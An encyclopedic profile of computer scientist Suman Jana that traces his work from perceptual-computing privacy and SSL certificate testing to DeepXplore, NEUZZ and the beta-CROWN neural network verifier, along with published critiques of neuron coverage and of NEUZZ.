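# Suman Jana: from systems security at UT Austin to testing and verifying neural networks at Columbia

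## Education, doctoral research and appointment at Columbia, 2003 to 2016

Suman Jana is an associate professor of computer science at Columbia University. He builds tools that find security flaws in software, and after moving to Columbia he extended them to neural networks, the trained programs behind most current artificial intelligence. On his homepage, he describes his aim as a single science of trustworthy computation that applies the same mathematics to ordinary programs, neural networks and AI agents (language models connected to tools so they can take actions). He lists 73 papers there, from 2008 to 2026.

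Jana earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering from Jadavpur University in India in 2003, a master's from the University of Utah in 2009 and a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2014, according to Columbia Engineering's profile, *Suman Jana*. His doctoral adviser was Vitaly Shmatikov, a specialist in security and privacy. UT Computer Science dates his thesis, "Security and Privacy in Perceptual Computing", to August 2014. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford in 2014 and 2015. He has been at Columbia since January 2016, according to the Columbia Data Science Institute, and started there as an assistant professor. Neither Columbia profile gives the date of his promotion to associate professor. It must have come after 2017, because the institute's profile mentions a prize from that year and calls him an assistant professor.

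### Testing, proof and neural networks

Two ways of checking software recur throughout Jana's career: testing and formal verification. Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results. A single failure shows that the program has an error, but successful tests show only that it handles the inputs tried. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a machine checking a billion per second would need almost 600 years. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The proof doesn't cover other properties or inputs outside the set, and finding a proof can take a great deal of computation.

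Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating a large number of inputs, running the software on each and watching for failures. It works well for finding crashes but poorly for finding wrong answers, because someone has to know the right answer to recognize a wrong one. Differential testing avoids this problem by giving the same input to several systems built for the same task and treating disagreement between their outputs as a sign of error.

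A neural network computes its answer through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. Many networks use ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with weights 1 and −3 and no constant, given the inputs 2 and 1, computes 2 − 3 = −1 and outputs 0. Given 2 and 0.5, it outputs 0.5. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network does well on a collection of examples, so a reviewer has no hand-written rules to read. Networks trained this way are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. For example, a changed photograph can look the same to a person but get a different label.

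### Darkly: limiting what a camera app can see

Jana's doctoral research dealt with perceptual computing, software that observes people and places through cameras, microphones and other sensors. Agresta (2014), in *Who Will Watch the Watchers?*, gives the example of an office worker who buys a $1.99 app to monitor her posture. The app needs the camera all day, and the camera also captures her computer screen and any credit card she leaves on the table.

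In his dissertation, *Security and privacy in perceptual computing*, Jana argued that the platform between the sensors and the apps is the right place to intervene, since it controls what an app can request. He redesigned one platform's interface so that apps could request narrow permissions instead of the whole camera feed. He also devised "peer group analysis", which compares an app's sensor use with that of similar apps and flags apps whose use is unusually high. A third project, Darkly, kept the existing interface and filtered the data passing through it.

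Jana, Narayanan and Shmatikov, in *A Scanner Darkly* (2013), assume that the device and its operating system are trustworthy and that the app may be malicious. One of their examples is a robot dog that chases a ball. Its app begins by requesting a picture from the camera through OpenCV, a popular image-processing library. Darkly puts its own library in front of OpenCV, with functions of the same names, so the request reaches Darkly first. A separate Darkly process, the only one with access to the camera, fetches the picture. It returns a record with the image's true size and format, but replaces the address of the pixels with a token, called an "opaque reference" in the paper, that the app cannot open.

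The app can still pass the token to other OpenCV functions, such as one that picks out everything of the ball's colour. Darkly runs that function on the real pixels and keeps the result hidden from the app. Many apps need nothing more, but the robot dog needs the ball's location, so Darkly releases some information after coarsening it.

Darkly coarsens positions and outlines by turning the image into a "sketch". It blurs the image, traces the contours in the blurred version and discards those that are very small or very wrinkled. Both steps are needed because the contours of a credit card leave its number readable, and software can often reverse a blur. A window on the user's screen shows the sketch that the app receives. The window has a dial from 0 to 11 that makes the sketch coarser, and the app gets no raw pixels even at 0.

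Some programs, such as face recognisers, need to run their own calculations on the image. Darkly allows these if they are written in a small, restricted language with no access to the network or the clock, and each run may return only a single 32-bit number. The prototype did not limit the number of runs, so a malicious app could have extracted more information by running calculations repeatedly. Jana and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say a limit would be easy to add.

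They tested Darkly on 20 existing applications, of which 18 ran without modification. Eleven of the 20 worked as before at the strongest privacy setting. Eight, including the security camera, the ball tracker and the corner finder, lost accuracy as the privacy level increased. The last, a QR code decoder, worked only at level 0. The paper plots the losses against the privacy level but gives no overall figure. The designers judged that usefulness "remains acceptable", but left an evaluation of usability for later. Frame rates were close to those of plain OpenCV.

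To check whether the 20 applications were typical, the team looked at 77 open-source projects that used OpenCV. They found that 54 never touched raw pixels and estimated that the design could support 68. A harder problem is that the outlines in a sketch can still reveal a gesture or how close two people are standing. Jana and colleagues doubted that anyone could prevent such inferences completely, except for certain kinds of application.

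In a post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, Jana wrote that he hoped designers of perceptual platforms would build in protections of this sort. Shmatikov told Agresta that he expected the approach to be widely used. It is not clear that this happened. Jana's own summary of his research's impact omits Darkly but includes NoFrak, a smaller project from the same period.

### NoFrak and Apache Cordova

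NoFrak addressed a flaw in "hybrid" phone apps, which developers write as web pages and run inside a browser embedded in the app. A framework connects the web code to the phone's contacts, camera and files through a bridge. The most popular framework at the time was PhoneGap, whose open-source version is Apache Cordova. Browsers keep content from different websites apart under the same-origin policy, and operating systems control what each app may do. Georgiev, Jana and Shmatikov showed in *Breaking and Fixing Origin-Based Access Control in Hybrid Web/Mobile Application Frameworks* (2014) that the frameworks did not connect these two protections, so an advertisement confined to its own frame on the page could call the bridge and use all of the app's permissions.

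PhoneGap's defence, a list of approved domains, did not work. On Android, it checked only the beginning of an address, so an app that approved foo.com also approved foo.com.evil.com. The defence was also too restrictive, because it was meant to block all unapproved content, which would have removed the advertisements that pay for free apps. Of the 7,167 PhoneGap apps in the team's survey, 2,124 approved every domain, and 3,328 loaded outside content over unencrypted connections.

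NoFrak lets the advertisement load but blocks its access to the bridge. When the app starts, NoFrak generates a random nine-digit token for each approved domain and puts it in browser storage that only pages from that domain can read. Every call to the bridge must carry a valid token. The advertisement comes from another domain and cannot read the token, so its calls fail. Developers had to rebuild their apps but did not have to change their code, and the checks lengthened calls by 0.24% to 5.86%. An attacker on the network could still steal a token by tampering with an unencrypted page from an approved domain, so NoFrak fully protects only apps that approve nothing but encrypted sites.

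The team wrote to the Cordova developers in December 2013 and again in January 2014, offering to help merge the code. After hearing nothing, Georgiev published the warning on a security mailing list as *Security Vulnerabilities in Apache Cordova / PhoneGap* (2014). Jana writes that Cordova later integrated NoFrak, and Cordova's records show at least a closely related change. Grieve (2014), in *CB-5988 Allow exec() only from file*, restricted the bridge by the origin of the calling code and introduced a "bridgeSecret" for the web code to request. Apache Cordova shipped this in version 3.6.0 that September. It is hard to say how much of NoFrak was adopted, because neither the description of the change nor its entry in the release notes mentions NoFrak, and Grieve's code checked origins differently. This type of defence also depends on the secret being hard to guess, and Apache Cordova (2015)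 disclosed that the Android version had generated it with too little randomness, a flaw it rated as low in severity.

### Frankencerts: disagreement as evidence of error

The project from these years most relevant to Jana's later work concerned SSL/TLS, the protocols that protect web traffic. When a browser opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement of its identity. The browser must follow a chain of signatures from that certificate to an authority it already trusts, checking dates and permitted uses, among other things. If it makes a mistake, an impostor can pose as the server and read the traffic. In 2012 Jana had co-written *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, about applications that use SSL/TLS libraries incorrectly. The new project was a search for errors in the libraries themselves.

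Brubaker, Jana and colleagues faced two obstacles in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2014). Random strings are useless as test inputs because almost none of them parse as certificates, and nobody has a list of correct answers for odd certificates that do parse. The developers of six well-known libraries had been using only 9 to 64 test certificates each.

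To create the inputs, the team scanned the internet and collected 243,246 real certificates. Their generator takes most fields of a new certificate from different, randomly chosen real ones. It adds up to ten extensions (optional fields that state, for example, what a key may be used for) and sometimes garbles their values. It then signs the result as a test authority that all the libraries are configured to trust. These "frankencerts" are readable as certificates but combine features that no real authority would put together.

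They used differential testing to check the results. They fed 8,127,600 frankencerts to eight libraries, including OpenSSL, GnuTLS and Mozilla's NSS, and also tested several web browsers. They dropped a planned ninth library, cryptlib, after discovering that it did not verify certificate chains. A script sorted the certificates by the combination of results they produced, which gave 208 distinct discrepancies. The researchers then read the source code of the libraries whose results differed and traced the discrepancies to 15 underlying causes.

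Several of the flaws were serious. MatrixSSL, a library aimed at embedded devices, accepted version 1 certificates as links in the chain. That old format has no field to show whether the holder may issue certificates to others, so anyone with a valid version 1 certificate could forge a certificate for any website. GnuTLS had a similar flaw with a subtler cause. Its developers meant to block such certificates, but the code cleared one setting when the check depended on another. No chain in the collection of real certificates would have exposed the GnuTLS error or most of the other flaws.

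A disagreement between libraries did not show which one was wrong, and the majority was not always right. In one case, six of the eight libraries rejected a kind of certificate that the standard allows at the end of a chain. MatrixSSL accepted it only because it ignored the relevant rule, so only GnuTLS had implemented the rule correctly. A few of the discrepancies were harmless, since the standard leaves some choices open. The method cannot detect a mistake that every library makes, and because all frankencerts are well formed, it also missed a GnuTLS bug that only malformed certificates trigger. Even so, this project seems to offer the strongest evidence of the three, because the flaws were in widely used code, where anyone could check them. Jana later applied the idea of disagreement as a warning sign to neural networks in DeepXplore, which won a best paper award at the Symposium on Operating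 Systems Principles (SOSP) in 2017.

### Prizes and fellowships

Jana's research won two prizes in 2014. Norman (2014), in *Ph.D. Student Wins Outstanding Research Award in Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, reports that he received the PET Award, given each year to the best paper on privacy, for his work on perceptual computing. The winning paper was *A Scanner Darkly*. Norman also reports that the work on SSL/TLS, the frankencerts paper, won the Best Practical Paper Award of the 2014 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

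Columbia's accounts differ on the year of another award from the IEEE symposium. Columbia Engineering dates his awards there to 2012 and 2014, while the Columbia Data Science Institute dates them to 2014 and 2016. 2012 looks more likely than 2016, because Columbia Engineering's selection of his publications includes a paper from the 2012 symposium, *Memento*, written with Shmatikov, and none from 2016. But the list is only a selection, so it doesn't settle the date.

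The sources also differ on how many best paper awards Jana has won. Columbia Engineering counts four, while the institute and Jana count six. The engineering profile does not mention the SOSP prize, so its age probably explains part of the gap. Jana's six include one from OSDI, another leading conference on operating systems, for later work on proving properties of programs. Only five of the six are named in these accounts: PET, SOSP, OSDI and two from the IEEE symposium, one of uncertain date.

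Jana also held a Google PhD Fellowship at Texas, which he and his co-authors acknowledge in the Darkly paper.

### The move to Columbia

Agresta reports that by the time Jana finished his doctorate, he had taken part in breaches of network security for Amazon and PayPal, at the companies' invitation. Columbia Computer Science's *Suman Jana, Protecting security and privacy in an age of perceptual computing*, written when he joined the faculty, describes his plans for the new post. He wanted to work with machine-learning researchers at the Data Science Institute to train classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, to pick out images containing hidden personal information. He also wanted to adapt program analysis, the automatic search for bugs in code, to look specifically for bugs that threaten security and privacy. He expected to work on privacy regulation as well.

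At that point Jana used machine learning mainly to secure other software. In 2018 the Army Research Office gave him a Young Investigator Award of $360,000 over four years. The award was for using machine learning to find and fix software bugs before they become security vulnerabilities, according to Columbia Science Commits' *Suman Jana Awarded an ARO Young Investigator Award* (2018).

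## Automated testing of software and neural networks, from 2016

At Columbia, Jana extended differential testing beyond SSL/TLS. He and various co-authors built SFADiff (2016), which compares web application firewalls, and NEZHA (2017), which compares PDF viewers as well as certificate checkers. He also applied the method to neural networks with Kexin Pei and Junfeng Yang at Columbia and Yinzhi Cao at Lehigh University. Pei had helped him build HVLearn, another tool for testing SSL/TLS libraries, and Yang and Cao had written a paper on making machine-learning systems forget data. Their 2017 paper, *DeepXplore*, presents their system as the first to use a neural network's internal workings to test it systematically.

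### DeepXplore

Developers usually test a neural network on labelled examples held back from training. People have to label these examples, which is slow, and the examples rarely include unusual situations. Adversarial examples need no new labels, but only because the alterations are too small to notice. DeepXplore can make visible changes, such as darkening a road scene, because it compares the outputs of several networks trained for the same task instead of asking a person for the right answer.

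It starts from a "seed", an unlabelled input that all the networks classify the same way, such as a photograph that three networks label as a car. It picks one network at random and alters the photograph until that network gives a different label from the others, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive.

The second aim relies on neuron coverage, a measure that Pei and colleagues modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network because almost any input runs all the code. In their experiments, ten random inputs ran every line of each network's Python code but activated fewer than 34% of its neurons. For a set of tests T, they define neuron coverage as

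(number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) ÷ (total number of neurons),

where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. The formula printed in the paper requires a neuron to exceed t for every input in T, but the text makes clear that one input is enough.

Suppose a network has 10 neurons and t is 0. If the first image activates 6 of them, coverage is 60%. If a second image activates 3 of the same neurons and 2 new ones, the total rises to 8 and coverage to 80%. A third image that activates only some of those 8 does not raise coverage, however unusual it is.

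DeepXplore combines its two aims into one score. With three networks, of which it has picked the third to disagree, the score for an input x is

F₁(x)[c] + F₂(x)[c] − λ₁F₃(x)[c] + λ₂f(x).

Here c is the label that all three networks gave the seed, and F₁(x)[c] is the probability that the first network assigns to c. The first two terms are high when the first two networks still give c a high probability. The third term lowers the score when the third network does too, and λ₁ sets its weight. In the last term, f(x) is the output of one neuron picked at random from those that no test has activated, and λ₂ sets the weight of coverage.

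Suppose the networks give "car" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and λ₁ is 1. Leaving coverage aside, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.8. If darkening the photograph changes the probabilities to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the score rises to 1.3. If the only other label is "face", the third network now labels the car as a face.

DeepXplore raises the score by gradient ascent. The gradient has one number for each pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. DeepXplore adds a multiple of the gradient to the image, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the networks disagree. Training a network involves a similar calculation, but it adjusts the network's weights instead of the input.

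DeepXplore limits how it changes images, because unrestricted changes could produce images that no camera would take. One rule allows it only to brighten or darken the whole image evenly. Another lets it change a single small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens, and a third lets it add small black patches that imitate dirt. With Android apps, it may add entries to the manifest (the file that lists an app's permissions and components) but not remove any, so that the app keeps working.

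### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, three for each of five datasets. They used 2,000 seeds in each run.

| Dataset | Task | Inputs causing disagreement, by network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognising handwritten digits | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet | Labelling photographs | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Udacity | Choosing a steering angle | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
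| Contagio/VirusTotal | Detecting malicious PDFs | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Drebin | Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

On average, DeepXplore needed less than a second on a laptop to generate such an input. In one example, a driving network based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design output a left turn for a picture of a bend, but a right turn, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

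The table counts inputs, not separate faults. Pei and colleagues point out that tiny changes to one such image can produce many more with the same cause, so the count alone is a poor measure of quality for vision tasks. Like the frankencerts project, DeepXplore cannot tell which system is wrong or catch a mistake that all of them share. It also has trouble finding disagreements between near-identical networks, and found none within 1,000 steps when the training sets of two networks differed by one image out of 60,000.

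With a number of tests equal to 1% of each original test set, DeepXplore's generated inputs covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples.

The team also retrained three small digit-recognition networks after adding 100 generated images to the 60,000 in the training set. They labelled the new images automatically by majority vote among the networks. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more than after adding the same number of random or adversarial images. That is a good improvement for so few images, but the team didn't repeat the experiment on larger networks.

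In another experiment, they trained a network on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1". They generated inputs on which this network disagreed with a correctly trained one, then searched the training data for similar images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled nines.

### Does higher neuron coverage mean better tests?

Jana and Pei also worked on DeepTest (2018), a follow-up that used neuron coverage to test driving networks. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), it transforms road images in a greedy search for higher coverage. It finds errors using "metamorphic relations", rules about how the output should respond to a change in the input, rather than by comparing several networks. For example, the steering angle should stay roughly the same if the image shifts slightly, so a large change suggests an error. In *Is Neuron Coverage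 a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues credit DeepTest with preliminary evidence that coverage is correlated with finding defects, but their own results suggest otherwise.

One problem is that coverage depends heavily on the threshold. For DenseNet121, an image classifier, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that ordinary test images covered 96% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 but 0.16% at 0.75. High coverage can also be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost every neuron, and reports further errors found after coverage was complete.

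*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) questions whether coverage helps to find errors. Its preliminary experiments suggest that adversarial examples are so widespread that a search for them will succeed whether or not coverage is high. DeepXplore's results seem consistent with this. In three runs on handwritten digits, it found 871, 789 and 734 disagreements without the coverage term, and 776, 680 and 658 with it. The term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point.

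Pei and colleagues argued that the coverage term made up for this by producing more diverse inputs. But they measured diversity as the average pixel-by-pixel distance between the generated images and their seed. A larger distance means that the images changed more, but they may not expose more kinds of error.

Harel-Canada and colleagues examined the link on a larger scale. They added a term to two standard methods for generating adversarial examples. The term evens out neuron activity within a layer so that more neurons pass the threshold. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, including two of DeepXplore's driving networks, and checked whether the networks made errors more often on the sets with higher coverage.

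Only 2 of 64 comparisons showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. The average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% without the added term to 35% with the term at its highest setting. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

Part of this fall is unsurprising, since adding a second goal to a search usually worsens its results on the first. The experiment also differed in method from DeepXplore, which activates one neuron at a time and allows visible changes. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider neuron coverage useless and warn mainly against using it as the objective when generating tests.

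The evidence from retraining is similar. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests from DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, and found that the networks' quality did not rise with coverage.

These criticisms weaken the case for using neuron coverage as a target or as a sign that testing is complete. They don't affect DeepXplore's use of disagreement to find errors without labels, or of gradients to search for disagreements. The inputs it found still show that at least one network was wrong. The measured gains from retraining also remain valid, though it is unclear whether coverage contributed to them.

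Researchers have since proposed many other coverage measures. Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, drops the threshold and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show that this measure can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the set. NLC's designers avoid this by updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.42%. The original neuron coverage doesn't have this problem, because a neuron that has passed the threshold stays covered.

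Kim and colleagues also argue that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. A test set made up only of rare cases may find many faults while covering little of what the network normally does. If they are right, a weak correlation with successful attacks is not enough to dismiss a coverage measure, but the measure would still need some other demonstrated benefit.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, looked for such benefits in language models. They used open models from families such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA, because measuring coverage requires access to the neurons. Coverage rose as expected with the variety of a test set in 26 of 33 configurations, and with the range of categories in 30 of 33. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the number of adversarial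 examples by 4.56% according to the abstract, or 3.35% according to the introduction. Either gain is small given how much computation coverage requires on a large model.

### NEUZZ and its re-evaluation

Jana built NEUZZ with Pei, Yang, Dongdong She and others to test ordinary software using a neural network, whereas DeepXplore treats the neural network as the software to test. Most popular fuzzers, including AFL, make random changes to existing inputs and keep any new input that reaches a new "edge", a jump from one block of code to another. These fuzzers find easy paths quickly but can then get stuck.

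*NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that calculates 3^(a+b) and has a bug that appears only when the result is between 1 and 2. Random changes to a and b will rarely produce a result in that range. A gradient could show how to change a and b, but the program's behaviour changes abruptly at each branch, so it has no useful gradient. NEUZZ therefore trains a neural network to imitate the program's branching, because the network's output changes smoothly and so has a gradient it can use.

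NEUZZ first runs AFL for an hour, which produces about 2,000 inputs on average, and records the edges that each input reaches. The network learns to predict from an input's bytes a number for each edge between 0 ("not reached") and 1 ("reached"). NEUZZ then selects an edge and calculates how strongly each byte affects the prediction for that edge. It steps the most influential bytes through their possible values from 0 to 255 and runs the real program on the results. Inputs that reach new edges go into the training data for the next round. NEUZZ uses the predictions only to choose which bytes to change, so a wrong prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false bug report.

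Dongdong She and colleagues tested NEUZZ on ten real programs for 24 hours each. It found 60 bugs, including 31 that no other fuzzer in the comparison found. AFL, the next best fuzzer, found 29. After the first hour, NEUZZ had reached more new edges than AFL on all ten programs. The gap ranged from 4,942 edges to AFL's 746 on readelf, a tool for inspecting program files, down to 376 to 374 on zlib, a small compression library.

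Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, could not reproduce this advantage. They ran NEUZZ and five other fuzzers on 23 programs, 30 times each, for 24 hours at a time. AFL reached more edges than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23. AFL++, an improved successor that She and colleagues had not included, gave the best coverage overall and found the most crashes. Nicolae and colleagues also built their own version, Neuzz++, which did better than NEUZZ on most programs but usually did worse than AFL++.

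They traced the weakness partly to the neural network. Dongdong She and colleagues had reported an accuracy of about 95%, but accuracy is misleading when most inputs miss most edges. For the text-matching library pcre2, always predicting "not reached" would be right about 96% of the time. The network in Neuzz++ was also right 96% of the time, but it identified only 3% of the edges that inputs reached.

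A second objection is that NEUZZ's design lets it find entirely new edges only by accident, because its training data contains only edges that some input has already reached. The original paper confirms that NEUZZ leaves out edges that no training input has reached.

NEUZZ's creators responded in She, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, by which time She had moved to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Pei to the University of Chicago. They called the main conclusion "entirely wrong" and listed several errors in the re-evaluation:

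- A missing line of code left NEUZZ in a slow mode that restarts the program for every input, while the other fuzzers ran in a mode 10 to 20 times faster.
- A wrong function name crashed NEUZZ's neural-network component partway through.
- The training data came from many different starting files, whereas NEUZZ needs small variations on a single file.
- The evaluation counted results from only one of the two folders where NEUZZ saves them.

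After correcting these errors, they ran NEUZZ and AFL five times each on four programs. NEUZZ reached more edges on all four, by 2% to 34%.

If the errors are as described, the finding that NEUZZ does worse than AFL is unreliable. Speed may not fully explain that finding, because Nicolae and colleagues also ran four programs with every fuzzer in the slow mode and still could not reproduce NEUZZ's original advantage over AFL. The other alleged errors could have affected that test too. But the reply covers only four programs, leaves out AFL++ and doesn't address the objection about unseen edges. In the slow-mode test, NEUZZ did beat AFL++, which lost more than half of its coverage on all four programs. However, neither side has shown NEUZZ beating AFL++ in the fast mode, which the AFL++ manual recommends.

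Nicolae and colleagues noted in 2023 that practitioners were not using fuzzers of this type. The idea of smoothing a program still led to further research. Jana describes his later work on binary analysis, the study of compiled programs, as an extension of NEUZZ. Another of his fuzzing projects, MoonShine, selects starting inputs for testing operating-system kernels. Jana reports that it became part of Syzkaller, Google's fuzzer for the Linux kernel.

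## Proving properties of neural networks and programs, from 2018

DeepXplore can find thousands of inputs on which networks disagree but, like any testing tool, it can't show what happens on inputs it hasn't tried. From 2018, Jana and colleagues worked on proofs that cover a whole set of inputs at once.

The property they most often tried to prove is local robustness. For an input x and a distance ε, it requires the network f to give the same answer, f(x′) = f(x), for every x′ whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most ε. The property concerns one starting input at a time and doesn't require the answer to be correct. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, a robustness proof may only establish that it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy.

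### ReluVal

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) described ReluVal, a verifier based on interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. All five authors were at Columbia. The lead author, Shiqi Wang, later worked with Jana on the better-known β-CROWN.

Their worked example is a toy network that steers a drone. Its inputs are x, the distance to an intruding aircraft, and y, the angle of approach. Two neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 20 when x is in [4, 6] and y is in [1, 5].

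Over these inputs, 2x + 3y ranges from 11 to 27 and x + y from 5 to 11. Subtracting the ranges gives a lowest output of 11 − 11 = 0 and a highest of 27 − 5 = 22, so the proof fails. But the output cannot be 22, because that would require x = 6 and y = 5 in one neuron and x = 4 and y = 1 in the other. ReluVal avoids this error by keeping the formulas for as long as it can. Their difference simplifies to x + 2y, which ranges from 6 to 16, so the property holds.

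Both sums in the example are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. When a neuron's input could be positive or negative, ReluVal has to replace formulas with fixed numbers, and the range may again become too wide. It then tests whether a point inside the input range violates the property. If it doesn't, ReluVal halves one input range and repeats the calculation on each half. In the example, one cut would have been enough even without formulas, because the output lies in [2, 16] when y is between 1 and 3, and in [6, 20] when y is between 3 and 5.

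The main comparison was with Reluplex, a leading verifier built on an SMT solver. An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. Both tools checked ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, choose between instructions such as "weak left" and "strong right".

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but the speedup varied widely across the 15 properties. On one property, ReluVal took 33 hours and Reluplex took 34, while on another, ReluVal took a tenth of a second and Reluplex took 43 minutes. On a third property, ReluVal finished in about four hours, while Reluplex ran for more than five days without reaching an answer. ReluVal can also check the pieces of an input range on separate processor cores, which is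 hard to do with an SMT solver.

The team also found that rounding errors had caused some of Reluplex's supposed counterexamples. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, and small errors can grow as they pass through a network's layers. ReluVal rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the range it computes always contains the true one.

Cutting input ranges works well for networks with five inputs but badly for those with hundreds. On a network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 pixels, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when every pixel could change by 1, and 721 when every pixel could change by 2. With larger changes, the share of images proved robust dropped quickly towards zero and more of the runs timed out.

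### β-CROWN

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) splits neurons into cases instead of splitting inputs. It treats verification as a minimization problem. Let f(x) be the network's score for the correct label minus its score for some other label. If the minimum of f over all allowed inputs is above zero, the other label never scores higher than the correct one. The verifier doesn't need to find the exact minimum, because any lower bound above zero is enough to prove this.

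ReLU makes this difficult because its graph has a bend. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. An earlier bound-propagation method, CROWN, encloses the bend between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is (z + 2)/2, which gives 1 at z = 0, where ReLU gives 0. Gaps like this make the final bound looser. CROWN works backwards from the output, using the lower line where a neuron raises f and the upper line where it reduces f. This leaves a single linear formula in the network's inputs, whose minimum is easy to calculate. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust α by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

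If the bound is still below zero, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks a neuron whose sign is uncertain and splits the problem into two cases. ReLU(z) is exactly z when z ≥ 0 and exactly 0 when z < 0, so that neuron no longer contributes a gap in either case. If both cases have bounds above zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits another neuron. The number of cases can double with each split, so 30 uncertain neurons could produce more than a billion cases.

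Fixing a neuron's sign also restricts which inputs belong to each case, and CROWN couldn't use that restriction. Linear programming solvers could, but they are slow and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). β-CROWN includes the restriction in the linear formula using a multiplier, β.

For example, suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1, the split neuron has input z = x − y, and the straight lines give f ≥ 2x − y + 2. The minimum of this formula is −1, at x = −1 and y = 1, so the proof fails. But x − y is −2 at that point, which is impossible in the case z ≥ 0. β-CROWN subtracts β(x − y) from the formula, with β ≥ 0. Since x − y is never negative in this case, the subtraction never raises the formula, and the result is still a valid lower bound on f. With β = 1 the formula becomes x + 2, which has a minimum of 1, and this proves the case. In the case z < 0, the verifier adds βz instead.

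Gradient ascent optimizes both β and α. It can stop at any point and the proof will still be sound, because every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound.

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three small image classifiers, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. It averaged 118, 78 and 6 seconds. A verifier based on linear programming averaged around 40 minutes or more on each classifier and ran out of time on over a third of the properties. This comparison somewhat overstates β-CROWN's advantage, since other groups had also moved to GPUs. The closest competitor, BaDNB, averaged 309, 166 and 11 seconds, so β-CROWN was roughly twice as fast as contemporary work.

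In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tightened the bounds further by adding cutting planes. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that holds for the real network but excludes some of the impossible combinations that the straight lines allow. It can link neurons in any layers. In their method, GCP-CROWN, a conventional optimisation program generates these inequalities on the main processor while bound propagation runs on the GPU. On the same three classifiers, average times fell to about 3 or 4 seconds, with no timeouts.

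Other networks remained difficult. GCP-CROWN proved one image classifier robust on 48.5% of the test images, while a standard attack failed on 65%, leaving 16.5% with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues note that the verification problem is in general NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### The α,β-CROWN verifier and its competition record

These methods are part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that Jana lists as the winner of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in each year from 2021 to 2025. Several groups share the credit. The papers on β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, two central methods, have the same three equal first authors: Shiqi Wang from Jana's group at Columbia, Huan Zhang at Carnegie Mellon, and Kaidi Xu, first at Northeastern and then at Drexel. Jana, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA are co-authors of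 both papers. Xue Lin of Northeastern is also a co-author of the β-CROWN paper, and Linyi Li and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) are co-authors of the GCP-CROWN paper. The verifier also depends on CROWN, the auto_LiRPA software library and several later additions.

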